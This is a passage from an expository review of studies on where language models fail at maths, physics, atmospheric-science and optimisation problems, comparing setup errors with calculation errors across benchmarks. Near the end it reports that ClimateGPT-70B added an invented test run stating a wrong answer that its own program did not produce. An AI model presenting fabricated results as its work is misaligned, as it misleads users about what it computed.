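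Their Tower of Hanoi test isolates execution better than Apple's. They labelled the disks randomly, so that a memorised solution would not help, and supplied a rule that determines each move directly. To find which disk to move, the model writes the move number in binary and looks for the last 1. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, and its last 1 is third from the right, so the model moves the third-smallest disk. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew.

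The formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition at all. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they prescribed one digit-by-digit method, the results fitted the formula. This supports their explanation and shows that a model may not follow a single procedure when none is prescribed.

Raju and Netrapalli inferred the mechanism from accuracy and did not observe it inside the models, so a good fit does not prove that attention causes the errors. A version in which the errors accumulate more slowly fitted about as well, with larger values of *q*. Their intervention provides better evidence. They reasoned that labelling each digit with its place would help a model attend to the right one, so they had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying. Flash then outperformed both its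 own earlier results and Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt.

### From long procedures to ordinary problems

These experiments show that models can make execution errors even when every step is given, and that these errors become more common as a procedure gets longer. The experiments can't measure how often execution errors cause failures on ordinary problems, because they don't require models to set up the problem.

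Ordinary problems are also much shorter. The longest in GSM8K take eight steps. At the 95.5% accuracy per step implied by Qwen3-32B's running totals, a model that answers without working would complete all eight only 69% of the time. This agrees with Cheng and colleagues' finding that execution is the weaker stage when models can't write out their working. At the accuracy implied by Gemini 2.5 Pro's results with reasoning, a model would complete all eight more than 98% of the time, so errors in carrying out given steps would be too rare to explain many failures on short problems.

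Competition problems need longer solutions, and their steps are harder than adding two-digit numbers, so models presumably make more errors on them. Some of those errors would rarely appear in these tests, such as the misremembered identities and faulty logic that Qin and colleagues counted as execution errors on MATH-500. But a model solving an ordinary problem can often check its answer with another method or use a program for a long calculation.

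## Which stage fails in physics and mathematical modelling?

In physics, language models seem to fail more often by setting up the problem wrongly than by miscalculating. In the two error analyses with the clearest categories, about two thirds of the labelled failures came from misreading the problem or applying the wrong physics, and 16% to 24% came from algebra or arithmetic. The strongest models of late 2026 rarely fail on comparable problems, and no single stage accounts for most of their failures. In open-ended modelling contests, models appear to fail more often in carrying out the steps than in setting up the problem, partly because graders there judge a formulation by whether it looks plausible.

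### Two wrong solutions

The first solution, from *PHYSELITE* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a collection of physics olympiad problems, has the right setup and wrong algebra. A gas of two-atom molecules expands from volume *V*₀/2 to *V*₀ while its pressure falls linearly from *P*₀ to *P*₀/2. The solver has to find the volume at which the gas switches from absorbing heat to releasing it, and the net heat absorbed.

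Qwen2.5-VL-72B correctly wrote the pressure as

*P* = 3*P*₀/2 − *P*₀*V*/*V*₀

It then correctly applied the first law of thermodynamics, by which the heat absorbed equals the rise in internal energy plus the work done:

d*Q* = (5/2)*nR* d*T* + *P* d*V*

Because *nRT* = *PV*, the internal-energy term is (15*P*₀/4 − 5*P*₀*V*/*V*₀) d*V*. Adding *P* d*V* gives

d*Q*/d*V* = 21*P*₀/4 − 6*P*₀*V*/*V*₀

The model wrote 27*P*₀/4 instead of 21*P*₀/4. The correct expression is zero at a volume of 7*V*₀/8, but the model's is zero at 9*V*₀/8, which the gas never reaches. Its net heat was 9*P*₀*V*₀/8 instead of 3*P*₀*V*₀/8. The model could have caught the mistake by comparing its net heat with the work, which it had correctly calculated as 3*P*₀*V*₀/8. The two must be equal because *PV*, and therefore the internal energy, is the same at the start and the end.

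In the second solution, the algebra is right and the setup is wrong. It comes from Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PHYSICS*, a set of problems from the qualifying exams that physics students take early in a PhD. A fixed source emits light of frequency *f*, and an observer moves past it in a straight line at speed *v*, coming no closer than a distance *d*. The solver has to find the frequency *f*′ that the observer measures at a distance *x* beyond the closest point. With β = *v*/*c*, where *c* is the speed of light, the answer is

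*f*′ = *f* (1 − β*x*/√(*x*² + *d*²)) / √(1 − β²)

Qwen3.5-9B gave the same expression without the division by √(1 − β²). It correctly worked out how fast the observer was receding but put this into the formula for slow observers, although the problem does not limit the speed. It had considered a relativistic formula but dropped it on a guess that the question came from an early textbook chapter that used the simpler one. At 60% of the speed of light, the observer at the closest point measures 1.25*f*, while the model's formula gives *f*.

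The relativistic formula the model considered would also have been wrong, because it holds only for an observer moving directly towards or away from the source. Zhao and colleagues labelled the error a "non-existent assumption", but the model had also recalled the wrong formula.

### Olympiad and university problems

PhysElite contains 11,586 problems from the training materials of Chinese olympiad contestants. Xu and colleagues tested 18 models on it without tools. Grok-4.2 did best, with 33.7% of answers correct, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 28.1%.

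Xu and colleagues then sampled 100 of Claude Opus 4.6's wrong answers, but they don't state who labelled them. Misreading the physical situation accounts for 31%, applying the wrong physical law for 25%, and misreading the geometry or a figure for 8%. Algebraic mistakes account for 18%, incomplete derivations for 13%, and purely numerical mistakes for 6%. The percentages add up to 101 for 100 answers, so at least one is slightly off. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model fails more often at setting up the problem than at the algebra that follows.

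An experiment that let Claude Opus 4.6 run Python on 400 of the problems roughly supports the labels. The model's accuracy rose by 15 percentage points. If its accuracy on these problems without Python was near its overall 28.1%, Python removed about a fifth of its failures, close to the 24% labelled as algebraic or numerical. The gain would probably be smaller on the full set, where a smaller share of the answers are numbers or equations.

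A written hint about the solution barely changed accuracy, raising Claude Opus 4.6's by 0.3 points and lowering GPT-5.2's by 0.5. This is surprising if setup is the main obstacle, though a hint about the method may not correct a misread diagram.

Some PhysElite failures may not fit either stage. In one published sample, the solver must project a spectrum with a CD-ROM, measure how a light sensor responds to it, and find the lamp filament's temperature. A language model cannot take those measurements, so a wrong temperature is weak evidence of poor physics reasoning.

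Zhao and colleagues examined a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, which failed 208 of 794 exam problems. They labelled 173 wrong answers from 118 of those problems, also without stating who did the labelling:

| Error | Wrong answers | Share | Problems affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing physics knowledge | 40 | 23.1% | 31 |
| Misread figure | 35 | 20.2% | 14 |
| Calculation error | 28 | 16.2% | 23 |
| Right physics, answer in the wrong form | 28 | 16.2% | 22 |
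| Unwarranted assumption | 19 | 11.0% | 18 |
| Misunderstood question | 19 | 11.0% | 15 |
| Incomplete answer | 4 | 2.3% | Not reported |

Missing knowledge, misread figures, unwarranted assumptions and misunderstood questions account for 65% of the wrong answers, close to the 64% for the corresponding PhysElite categories. Misread figures rank second when counted by answers but sixth when counted by problems, because two circuit problems produced 17 of the 35 wrong answers in that category.

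The labels also leave out 90 of the 208 failed problems (43%). In 41 of these, the model ran out of space before finishing, and it may have been stuck on either the physics or the algebra. In the other 49, Zhao and colleagues did not single out a clear error.

Wrong reference answers can cause any such analysis to count correct answers as failures. When Zhao and colleagues revised the test set in 2026, they had models solve each problem without seeing the reference and then compared the results. This led them to correct a reference answer in 245 of the 1,034 problems they kept. They also removed 75 problems that all five leading models had missed and that had confirmed defects. Xu and colleagues checked 800 PhysElite problems, mainly against the scanned originals, and found no faulty solution steps. Checking against the originals is less likely to find answers that were already wrong in the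 source.

### Thermodynamics marked by people

Human experts assigned the error labels in Loubet, Zittlau and colleagues (2025), *Using large language models for solving thermodynamic problems*. They wrote 13 simple and nine advanced problems, gave each to the models three times, and marked the answers as they would an exam. For every half point lost, they recorded a penalty and its main cause.

Numerical errors caused a smaller share of the penalties on advanced problems than on simple ones. On the simple problems, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral's le Chat received 238 penalties, 34% for numerical errors and 30% for wrong assumptions. On the advanced problems, the same models received 1,192 penalties, 5% for numerical errors, 28% for wrong assumptions and 51% for "context confusion", which means missing the necessary context or losing direction completely.

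These shares measure lost marks, and a model that gets confused early also loses the marks for every later step, including calculations it never attempted. The 51% therefore probably overstates how often confusion was the original mistake. Being able to run code also matters. Llama 3.1 and le Chat could not run code and received 70 of the 80 numerical penalties on the simple problems. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could, and only 6 of their 570 penalties on the advanced problems were numerical.

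### Research-level physics

*PRL-BENCH* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) turns 100 recent *Physical Review Letters* papers into research tasks without a prescribed method. Six models attempted the tasks with a code interpreter but no search tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 44 out of 100.

GPT-5 graded the work and assigned one error type to each failed subtask. Using the wrong physical model or formula was the most common error for most of the language models, at 47% of errors for GPT-5.4, 51% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 56% for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro. Calculation errors made up roughly 20% to 30% for most models, and faulty derivations 8% to 13%. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many failures these percentages represent.

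Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception, because 64% of its errors were incomplete or unsupported answers. On PhysElite, only 13% of its labelled errors were incomplete derivations. The length and openness of a task can therefore change the kinds of errors a model makes.

It is also hard to tell a wrong physical model from a failed computation in these tasks. One task asks for properties of a quantum system on a grid, and one of its reference answers is 29.2609913710. A wrong number could come from an unsuitable approximation or from a simulation that ran badly. The cause is harder to identify because the grader's instructions give the reference answers and marking points but not a worked solution.

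The newest analysis, *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory, the mathematical framework of particle physics. The problems ranged from graduate to early research level. GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 75, and twelve models scored over 95%.

Claude Opus 5 classified the failures. Liu and colleagues report the shares separately for the stronger and weaker halves of the models. The models' accuracy figures imply about 70 failures for the stronger half and 470 for the weaker.

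| Error | Stronger half | Weaker half |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong physics or method | 23.4% | 47.2% |
| Calculation | 21.6% | 18.6% |
| Familiar result used instead of the one required | 23.4% | 13.4% |
| Instructions not followed | 31.5% | 20.8% |

Wrong physics was the main cause of failure only for the weaker models. Among the stronger ones, the most common cause was failure to follow instructions, which often has little to do with physics. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, found both solutions of an equation but did not put them in the box that the prompt required. The other three causes were almost equally common among the stronger models, though 70 failures are too few to rank them.

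The classification rules probably reduce the share of errors classed as wrong physics somewhat, because they allow Claude Opus 5 to use that class only if none of the other three fits. Three human experts checked a sample of the model's verdicts on whether answers were correct and agreed with 98% of them, but they did not check how it classified the errors.

### When a familiar result overrides the problem

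In Liu and colleagues' third class, *strong-prior errors*, a model replaces the problem's conditions, or its own correct result, with something familiar from textbooks. These errors do not fit neatly into either formulation or execution. For example, one problem defines a conserved charge through a particular transformation. Kimi K3 set up the problem correctly and derived the right expression, but then multiplied it by the elementary charge *e* to match the usual textbook definition of electric charge.

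The same tendency appears in the other studies under different labels. A simple problem in Loubet and colleagues' study describes a gas process without heat exchange but does not state that the process is reversible. All five models they tested assumed that it was, in all three attempts, and used the standard formula for that case. Loubet and colleagues count this as a wrong assumption. In an advanced problem, le Chat wrote that it was making the same assumption "for simplicity". OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, later solved the simple problem fully in one of three attempts.

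A strong prior can also cause a model to misread a figure. Zhao and colleagues describe a problem whose figure shows one cylinder inside another, with the inner radius labelled *b* and the outer radius *a*. Qwen3.5-9B followed the more common convention, with *a* as the inner radius, and got the signs of the charges wrong. Strong-prior errors may therefore be more common in the other studies than their categories suggest.

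When a result is familiar, a model can also give the correct answer despite a faulty derivation. Liu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 compare the models' correct answers with their derivations, and it judged that an average of 7.2% of the answers did not follow from the working. Llama 4 Maverick, for instance, derived one value for a matrix entry, then used a different and correct one in the final calculation without explaining the change. It may have remembered the correct value. The human experts agreed with only 73% of these judgements, so the 7.2% is rough.

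### The categories side by side

The following table places each study's labels under formulation, formula recall or execution. A question mark means the label could belong in another column.

| Study and failures labelled | Formulation | Formula recall | Execution | Unclear or neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues: 100 wrong answers | Misread situation 31%; misread geometry or figure 8% | Wrong physical law 25% (?) | Algebra 18% (?); numbers 6% | Incomplete 13% |
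| Zhao and colleagues: 173 wrong answers | Misread figure 20.2%; misunderstood question 11.0%; unwarranted assumption 11.0% (?) | Missing knowledge 23.1% (?) | Calculation 16.2% | Wrong answer form 16.2%; incomplete 2.3% |
| Loubet and colleagues: 1,192 penalties, advanced problems | Wrong assumptions 28% | Wrong equations 10% (?) | Numbers and signs 5% | Context confusion 51%; rambling answers 5% |
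| Zhang and colleagues: number not reported | Wrong model or formula, about 45–55% for most models (?) | Included under formulation | Calculation, about 20–30% for most models | Faulty derivation 8–13% for most models; incomplete |
| Liu and colleagues: about 70 failures, stronger half | Wrong physics or method 23.4% (?) | Included under formulation | Calculation 21.6% (?) | Familiar result 23.4%; instructions 31.5% |
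| Liu and colleagues: about 470 failures, weaker half | Wrong physics or method 47.2% (?) | Included under formulation | Calculation 18.6% (?) | Familiar result 13.4%; instructions 20.8% |

Formulation errors and formula-recall errors are the hardest to tell apart. A model that uses the wrong law may never have learned the right one, or it may have learned it but failed to match it to the problem. "Missing knowledge" in Zhao and colleagues' analysis also covers leaving out a physical effect, which could have either cause. We therefore can't tell from the studies how many of these errors supplying the formula would prevent.

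Some published examples of execution errors are also doubtful. Xu and colleagues illustrate algebraic errors with a problem about electrons moving in a circle of radius 18 centimetres. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the right equations but used a radius of 18 metres. That is a mistake in parameter extraction or unit conversion, and their own definitions class unit conversion mistakes as numerical, not algebraic. Liu and colleagues give an example of a calculation error in which GPT-5.6 Terra got a particle's mass wrong by a factor because it misjudged how the problem had scaled a field. Another labeller could reasonably call that a formulation error.

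Relabelling such cases would change the shares but probably not the main result for PhysElite and *PHYSICS*. In both, the categories under formulation and formula recall are more than twice as large as those under execution. For the stronger models in quantum field theory, relabelling a few cases could change the order.

### Why an early first error proves little

Xu and colleagues also recorded where each model first went wrong. Three model judges split every solution into key steps and graded each step as correct, partly correct or wrong. The first error, meaning the earliest step not graded correct, came on average at step 2.48 for Claude Opus 4.6, 1.62 for Kimi K2 Thinking, 1.57 for GPT-4o and about 1.4 for weaker open models. Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed at the first step in 96.8% of cases.

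The number of the step where a model first goes wrong does not show whether the setup failed, because it depends on how the judge divides the solution. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find the thickness of a transparent film from a graph of the light passing through it. The judge counted three correct steps: recognising interference, finding which frequencies pass best and deriving the spacing between them. At the fourth step, the model read the spacing from the graph as 10 terahertz instead of about 2.35, and so got a thickness of 11.5 micrometres instead of about 50. If the judge had counted the first three steps as one, the first error would have been at step 2 instead of step 4. Either way, misreading the graph was a setup error, and it came after most of the algebra.

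A model that is equally unreliable at every step would also tend to make its first error early. Suppose a solution has five steps and the model fails each one 30% of the time, whether the step involves setup or algebra. The model then completes 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of its solutions without error. In the rest, the first error comes at step 2.3 on average. Claude Opus 4.6's results were similar, with about 17% of problems completed and an average first error at step 2.48. Its early errors could therefore occur without any special weakness in setup. Xu and colleagues suggest that the position of the first error reflects a model's general ability.

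Some of the steps counted as errors also had only minor faults. One judge gave half marks to a correct entropy formula because the solution did not explain why it applied, while a human expert gave it full marks. Claude Opus 4.6 received partial credit on 46% of its failed steps. Grok-4.2 answered 33.7% of problems correctly but completed only 21.8% without a marked-down step, so at least 11.9% of its solutions contained a "first error" and still reached the right answer.

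Comparisons between topics are somewhat more informative, because the models are the same. Among the eight best proprietary models, first-step errors were over 20 percentage points more common in optics than in thermodynamics. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a weakness in setting up optics problems, which often depend on the paths of light rays. But the models also gave fewer correct answers in optics, so later steps may be harder there too. The judges' grades also differed from human grades more in optics than in any other topic.

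### Modelling contests

By contrast, an April 2026 study of mathematical modelling contests found that language models proposed plausible mathematical models but were weak at solving them, writing the code and validating the results. In these contests, a team receives an open question about the real world, chooses its own assumptions and writes a report.

Part of the difference comes from how graders judge the formulation. A physics exam problem has a reference answer, so a wrong setup normally produces a visibly wrong result. An open question has many acceptable formulations and no single correct answer, so graders use a rubric and can reward a formulation for being reasonable and well explained. By that standard, Qwen3.5-9B's formula for the moving observer might have passed, since it is a common approximation with a clear justification. The assumption of a reversible process in the thermodynamics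 problem might have passed too.

Weak execution is easier to see in a contest report than weak formulation, because a reader can check whether the code runs and whether the team compared its predictions with data. But some of these failures may begin in the formulation. If a team chooses a model that needs unavailable data or has equations the team can't solve, it will lose marks for solving and validation, even though the original mistake was the choice of model.

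Contest tasks also require more execution than exam questions. An exam answer may need a page of algebra, while a contest entry needs working code, results and tests of how much the results depend on the assumptions. Models may therefore be better at suggesting a reasonable approach than at finding the one correct setup, but still fail more often when they have to turn that approach into a complete, tested analysis.

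## What errors remain when a program does the calculating?

When a language model writes a program and a computer runs it, most of the remaining errors are in the setup, such as a wrong method, a misused quantity or a missing condition. On textbook problems in atmospheric science, capable models scored about the same with a program as without one, so arithmetic errors can't have caused many of their failures. In optimisation, models often write programs that run normally but solve the wrong problem.

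A program does the arithmetic and stores each intermediate result under a name, so it largely removes both arithmetic and state-tracking errors. But the model can now make coding mistakes.

### Program-aided prompting

In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) gave OpenAI's Codex a few example problems with solutions written in Python. Codex then wrote a program for each new problem, and Python computed the answer. In one example, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The program multiplies 5 by 3, subtracts the result from 23 and returns 8.

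On GSM8K, Codex solved 65.6% of problems with a chain of thought and 72.0% with programs. GSM-Hard is a harder version that replaces one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. On it, Codex solved 23.1% with a chain of thought and 61.2% with programs. Programs therefore removed about a fifth of the failures on GSM8K and half of those on GSM-Hard.

Gao and colleagues compared Codex's chains of thought on 25 questions with and without the large numbers. The reasoning was nearly identical in 16 cases, so they concluded that the main problem was arithmetic. But large numbers also seem to affect the setup. Accuracy with programs was 11 points lower on GSM-Hard than on GSM8K, although Python handles seven-digit numbers as easily as small ones. Yang and colleagues later found a similar rise in reasoning errors with larger numbers. Some of the altered questions may also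 have stopped making sense.

### Atmospheric science problems solved in code

Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, tested much newer models on AtmosCoder-Bench, a set of 436 problems from 13 textbooks. They removed the formulas that some textbooks supplied. For each problem, the model had to write a Python function that computes the answer. If the code didn't run, the model received the error message and could try again, up to five attempts in all. If the code ran but gave a wrong answer, the model couldn't try again. An answer counted as correct only if every quantity the problem asked for was within 5% of the reference.

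Accuracy ranged from 97.6% for GPT-5.5 with reasoning to 41.1% for Qwen-2.5-72B, a 2024 model. Three of the models also answered the same problems directly, without a program. These are the results in percent:

| Model | Reasoning | With a program | Direct answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | On | 97.6 | 95.6 | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | Off | 90.8 | 88.1 | +2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | On | 91.1 | 90.2 | +0.9 |
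| DeepSeek-V4-flash | Off | 81.7 | 83.1 | −1.4 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | On | 88.5 | 85.5 | +3.0 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | Off | 79.4 | 80.3 | −0.9 |

Arithmetic can't have caused many of the failures, or programs would have raised the scores much more. Turning reasoning on made a larger difference, raising accuracy by 7 to 9 points when the models wrote programs. Python was already doing the arithmetic, so most of that gain must have come from better setups or better code. Better code can't explain much of the gain for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-flash, because over 99% of their programs ran on the first attempt even with reasoning off.

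The near-tie is limited evidence because answers with small arithmetic errors can still fall within the 5% margin, and a program may fix some answers while spoiling others. A program may also have more errors to fix on harder problems. Xu and colleagues found that Python raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on olympiad physics by 15 points.

Not all of the small differences in the table are due to arithmetic. With reasoning on, GPT-5.5 gave no direct answer in 7 of its 1,308 attempts because its working exceeded the length limit. Those attempts account for about half a point of its 2-point difference.

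In other cases, writing a program led a model to a different method. One problem asks how high a layer of air must rise before fog forms. Rising air cools by 9.8 °C per kilometre, but its dew point, the temperature at which water condenses, also falls by about 2 °C per kilometre. The gap between the two starts at 6.1 °C and closes at about 8 °C per kilometre, so fog forms after a rise of 0.76 kilometres. With reasoning off, GPT-5.5 ignored the falling dew point in all three direct attempts and answered about 0.61 kilometres. When it had to write a program, it searched numerically for the height at which the air becomes saturated and got the right answer all three times.

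### Errors that survive exact arithmetic

Some of the remaining failures are simple mistakes in setting up an equation. In one problem, air flows towards the centre of a cyclone at 3 metres per second, in a layer 1 kilometre deep. The model has to find how fast the air rises within a radius of 500 kilometres. The air enters through the side of a cylinder, with area 2π*R*Δ*z*, and leaves through the top, with area π*R*². Setting the two flows equal gives

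*w* = 2*u*Δ*z*/*R* = 2 × 3 × 1,000 / 500,000 = 0.012 metres per second

Eleven of the 16 model settings left out the factor of 2 in at least one run and got 0.006. Python evaluated their formula correctly.

Other failures occur when the model has to recall a formula, which Python can evaluate but can't supply. One problem requires calculating the number of sea-spray drops of a certain size, using a named formula from 1986 whose coefficients and exponents the model must remember. Models failed it in 11 of the 16 settings.

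Long chains of equations also remain difficult. Calculating how far the humidity in a cloud exceeds saturation requires combining several physical relations and converting between many units. The correct answer is 0.52%, but the models got it wrong in 12 of the 16 settings, and their wrong answers spanned more than 40 orders of magnitude. They made mistakes in different places, including the formula for saturated vapour and the average droplet size. A program prevents arithmetic slips, but each additional equation gives the model another chance to make a mistake in what it writes.

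Ran and colleagues conclude that the strongest models are limited mainly by how well they judge which method applies. But GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 97.6%, which leaves only about ten failures per run, too few to say much about the causes.

Multiple-choice questions can hide these errors. The researchers took problems from another atmospheric-science test and removed those with faulty answer keys. After correction for guessing, three models scored 12 to 27 points higher when they picked from four options than when they had to give their own answer. Some had calculated a wrong value and then chosen the nearest option.

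### When the standard method no longer applies

To test judgement more directly, Ran and colleagues changed one condition in each of 67 problems so that the usual method gave a wrong answer. They recorded that wrong answer in advance.

One of these problems concerns two balls that roll straight towards each other on a frictionless surface. The Earth's rotation deflects them slightly, and the model has to find the speed at which they just miss. If the balls have diameter *d* and start with their centres a distance *S* apart, the usual approximation is

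*v* = *fS*²/(4*d*)

Here *f* measures the effect of the Earth's rotation at that latitude. The approximation assumes that the balls are small compared with the distance between them. The exact answer is

*v* = *f*(*S*² − *d*²)/(4*d*)

When *S* is 100 times *d*, the approximation differs from the exact answer by only 0.01%. The altered problem uses balls 4 centimetres wide with their centres 8 centimetres apart, so the approximation is a third too high. In 18 of 27 runs, the model's answer exactly matched the approximation. Seven of the nine model settings produced this answer at least once.

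Changing one word had a similar effect in another problem. The original described an "east wind", which blows from the east, and the altered version described an "eastward wind", which blows towards the east. Eight of 27 runs gave a temperature change of the right size but with the sign that fitted the original.

GPT-5.5 with reasoning failed 3% of the altered problems whose originals it had solved, and Qwen-3.5-9B without reasoning failed 36%. The 36% overstates the effect of the changes, because a small model often solves a problem in one run and fails it in the next. Qwen's overall accuracy fell by 9.5 points, from 66.7% on the originals to 57.2% on the altered versions. The 3% probably understates the difficulty for strong models, because the researchers kept only problems that a strong model had solved, and GPT-5.5 had proposed most of them. The runs that exactly reproduced a predicted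 wrong answer are better evidence that models fall back on a familiar method.

### A small optimisation problem

Optimisation problems separate setup from calculation more sharply than most quantitative problems do. The model writes an *objective*, the quantity to maximise or minimise, and the *constraints* that any solution must satisfy. A program called a solver then finds the best solution. If all the expressions are linear, the problem is a *linear programme*.

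Suppose a bakery makes *x* trays of bread and *y* trays of cakes a day. It earns 30 pounds on a tray of bread and 40 on a tray of cakes. The oven holds 50 trays a day in total. A tray of bread takes one hour of work and a tray of cakes takes two, and the staff can work 80 hours. Customers buy at most 35 trays of cakes. The linear programme is:

maximise 30*x* + 40*y*

subject to

*x* + *y* ≤ 50 (oven)
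*x* + 2*y* ≤ 80 (work)
*y* ≤ 35 (cake sales)
*x*, *y* ≥ 0

Leaving out a constraint can change the answer or have no visible effect:

| Version | Bread | Cakes | Profit | Can the bakery do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 20 | 30 | 1,800 | Yes |
| Without the work limit | 15 | 35 | 1,850 | No, it takes 85 hours |
| Without the cake limit | 20 | 30 | 1,800 | Yes |

All three versions run, and the solver reports an optimal solution for each. Without the work limit, the solution is optimal for a bakery with unlimited staff time. Without the cake limit, the answer is right only because the best plan has fewer than 35 trays of cakes. If the bakery later has 100 hours of work available, the complete version gives 15 trays of bread and 35 of cakes, for a profit of 1,850. The version without the cake limit gives 50 trays of cakes and a profit of 2,000, although customers will buy only 35.

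### Programs that run but are wrong

In *ReLoop*, Lian, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how often models write optimisation programs that run but give wrong answers. They built RetailOpt-190, a set of 190 problems in which a retailer plans orders and stock over many weeks. Products expire, storage is limited, and some products can replace others. They also used MAMO-ComplexLP, an existing set of shorter problems with fewer interacting constraints.

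| Problem set | Model | Programs that gave a solution | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetailOpt-190 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.1% | 22.6% |
| RetailOpt-190 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 0.5% |
| MAMO-ComplexLP | Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1% | 70.4% |
| MAMO-ComplexLP | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.6% | 60.1% |

The 0.5% is one problem out of 190. An answer counted as "correct" if its optimal cost matched the one the researchers got by solving their own hand-written formulation. On RetailOpt-190, the two had to agree to within 0.01%, with a looser margin for 20 problems that involve rules such as minimum orders. Nobody checked the models' constraints one by one.

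DeepSeek's 90-point gap between runnable and correct programs on RetailOpt doesn't hold for optimisation in general. On MAMO-ComplexLP, its gap was about 34 points. The RetailOpt problems are also all built from 38 variations on one basic scenario, each with five sets of numbers, so a single misunderstanding of how stock ages could make a model fail nearly all of them.

One common error was about which product can replace another. The problems let premium stock meet demand for the basic product, but not the reverse. In a pilot with four leading models, about 35% of attempts got this direction wrong. Another error is to leave out the condition that the shops start with no old stock. The solver can then use unlimited free stock, and the total cost falls to about zero.

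Some of the failures may come from the test itself. The published sample prompt includes an equation that divides each product's supply among the shops' distribution centres in fixed shares, and it requires the model to follow that equation exactly. The published reference formulation, however, lets each centre order its own amount. If the reference solver does the same, the two versions can give different costs when one centre runs short of storage, and a model that followed the prompt would be marked wrong.

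Wrong formulations were a much bigger problem for Claude Opus 4.6 than code that didn't run. When a prompt asked it to write out the mathematics before the code, 93.7% of its programs gave a solution and 31.1% were correct. After further repairs, all of them gave a solution, but the share that were correct stayed at 31.1%.

*OptiLoop* (2026) found much the same in a system that repairs optimisation programs for cooperating agents. The failures left after repair were mostly errors of structure or interpretation, not syntax. Some came from descriptions that allow several reasonable formulations, so a single reference answer can't settle which is right.

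### Finding a missing constraint

Lian and colleagues look for missing constraints by changing a number drastically and solving again. In the bakery problem, cutting the cake limit to a thousandth of its value lowers the profit from 1,800 to about 1,500 in the complete version, but leaves it at 1,800 in the version without the limit. *ReLoop* treats a change of less than 5% as a sign that the constraint is missing and asks the model to repair the program.

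This step raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on MAMO-ComplexLP from 75.4% to 79.8%. It did not improve strict accuracy on RetailOpt-190, where most wrong programs had deeper faults and still responded plausibly to the changes.

The test also relies on a language model to identify the constraint correctly. *ReLoop* shrinks upper limits but multiplies minimum requirements by 100. If the model mistook the cake limit for a minimum requirement, the limit would rise to 3,500 and the profit would not change, so *ReLoop* would flag a correct program. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) points out that changing the capacity in a program requires knowing which number is the capacity. In its method, a model therefore lists every number and its role before writing the program, so that the list can be checked against the text.

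Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, compare whole formulations instead of single answers. They use an automatic solver to search for a plan that one version allows and the other forbids. For the bakery, baking 40 trays of cakes and no bread is one such plan. It fits the oven and takes exactly 80 hours, but it breaks the cake limit. It reveals the missing constraint even though both versions have the same best plan.

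The researchers applied this method to 3,034 problems, with models of six sizes writing both the mathematics and the code. At first they could prove that the mathematics and the code described the same problem in 43.2% of outputs. Some of the rest were undecided rather than mismatched. After repairs, the share with a proven match rose to 88.2%, but only 40.2% of outputs both matched and gave the correct answer. In another 48% of outputs, the code carried out the written mathematics but the answer was wrong, which suggests that the model set up the problem incorrectly.

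Wrong reference answers probably account for some of that 48%. *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, a survey by Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026), reports error rates of 15% to 54% in the answers of common optimisation test sets. Checking only the final value can also miss errors. The survey describes a model that reached the correct value with only half of the required constraints. It attributes 21% to 31% of failures to pure coding errors, which leaves most failures to errors in formulating the problem.

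### How writing code changes the test

As the fog example shows, having to write a program can change the method a model chooses. The format of the request also affects the results. When Lian and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to write out the mathematics before the code, the share of its RetailOpt programs that gave a solution fell from 91.1% to 53.2%, while the share that were correct rose from 0.5% to 3.7%. With the same prompt, OptMATH-32B, which was trained to go straight from a problem to code, fell from 56.2% to 30.0% on MAMO-ComplexLP, and 84 of its programs crashed.

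Models that are weak at programming can also fail problems they set up correctly. Ran and colleagues gave Qwen-3.5-9B a second prompt that allowed only code, with no reasoning in words beforehand. Its accuracy fell from 63.4% to 52.7%, while that of GPT-5.5 without reasoning fell by only 1.9 points. The number of problems per run for which Qwen never produced working code rose from 2 to 37. In one of them, it wrote all the right equations but did not give the function's inputs their default values, so the code could not run.

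Thirty-five extra failures out of 436 can explain at most 8 points of the 10.7-point loss, though the researchers attribute all of it to this coding mistake. The rest may be chance, or Qwen may have set up some problems less well because it couldn't reason first.

Difficulty with coding explains less of the failure of ClimateGPT-70B, an older model specialised for climate science. It scored 3.1% when it wrote programs and 4.1% when it answered directly, so it could rarely solve the problems either way. On one problem, it wrote a correct program, then added an invented test run that gave the answer as 1,500,000. The program correctly returned 0.000005. The researchers graded the program's output, so the model got credit despite the wrong answer in its text.

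## How much does it help to supply the formula?

Supplying the formula helps most when a problem depends on a specialised equation that a model can't recall exactly. On medical calculations, it raised the accuracy of six small and mid-range models by 18 to 50 points. On atmospheric science problems, it raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by less than 2 points but a 9-billion-parameter model's by 18.5. Even with the right formula, models still use wrong values, units or conditions.

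### What a formula leaves undone

A formula is a general relation, and a formulation is that relation with the values, units and conditions of one problem filled in. The difference is easy to see in MedCalc-Bench, a set of problems in which a model reads a patient note and calculates a value or risk score that doctors normally get from an online calculator.

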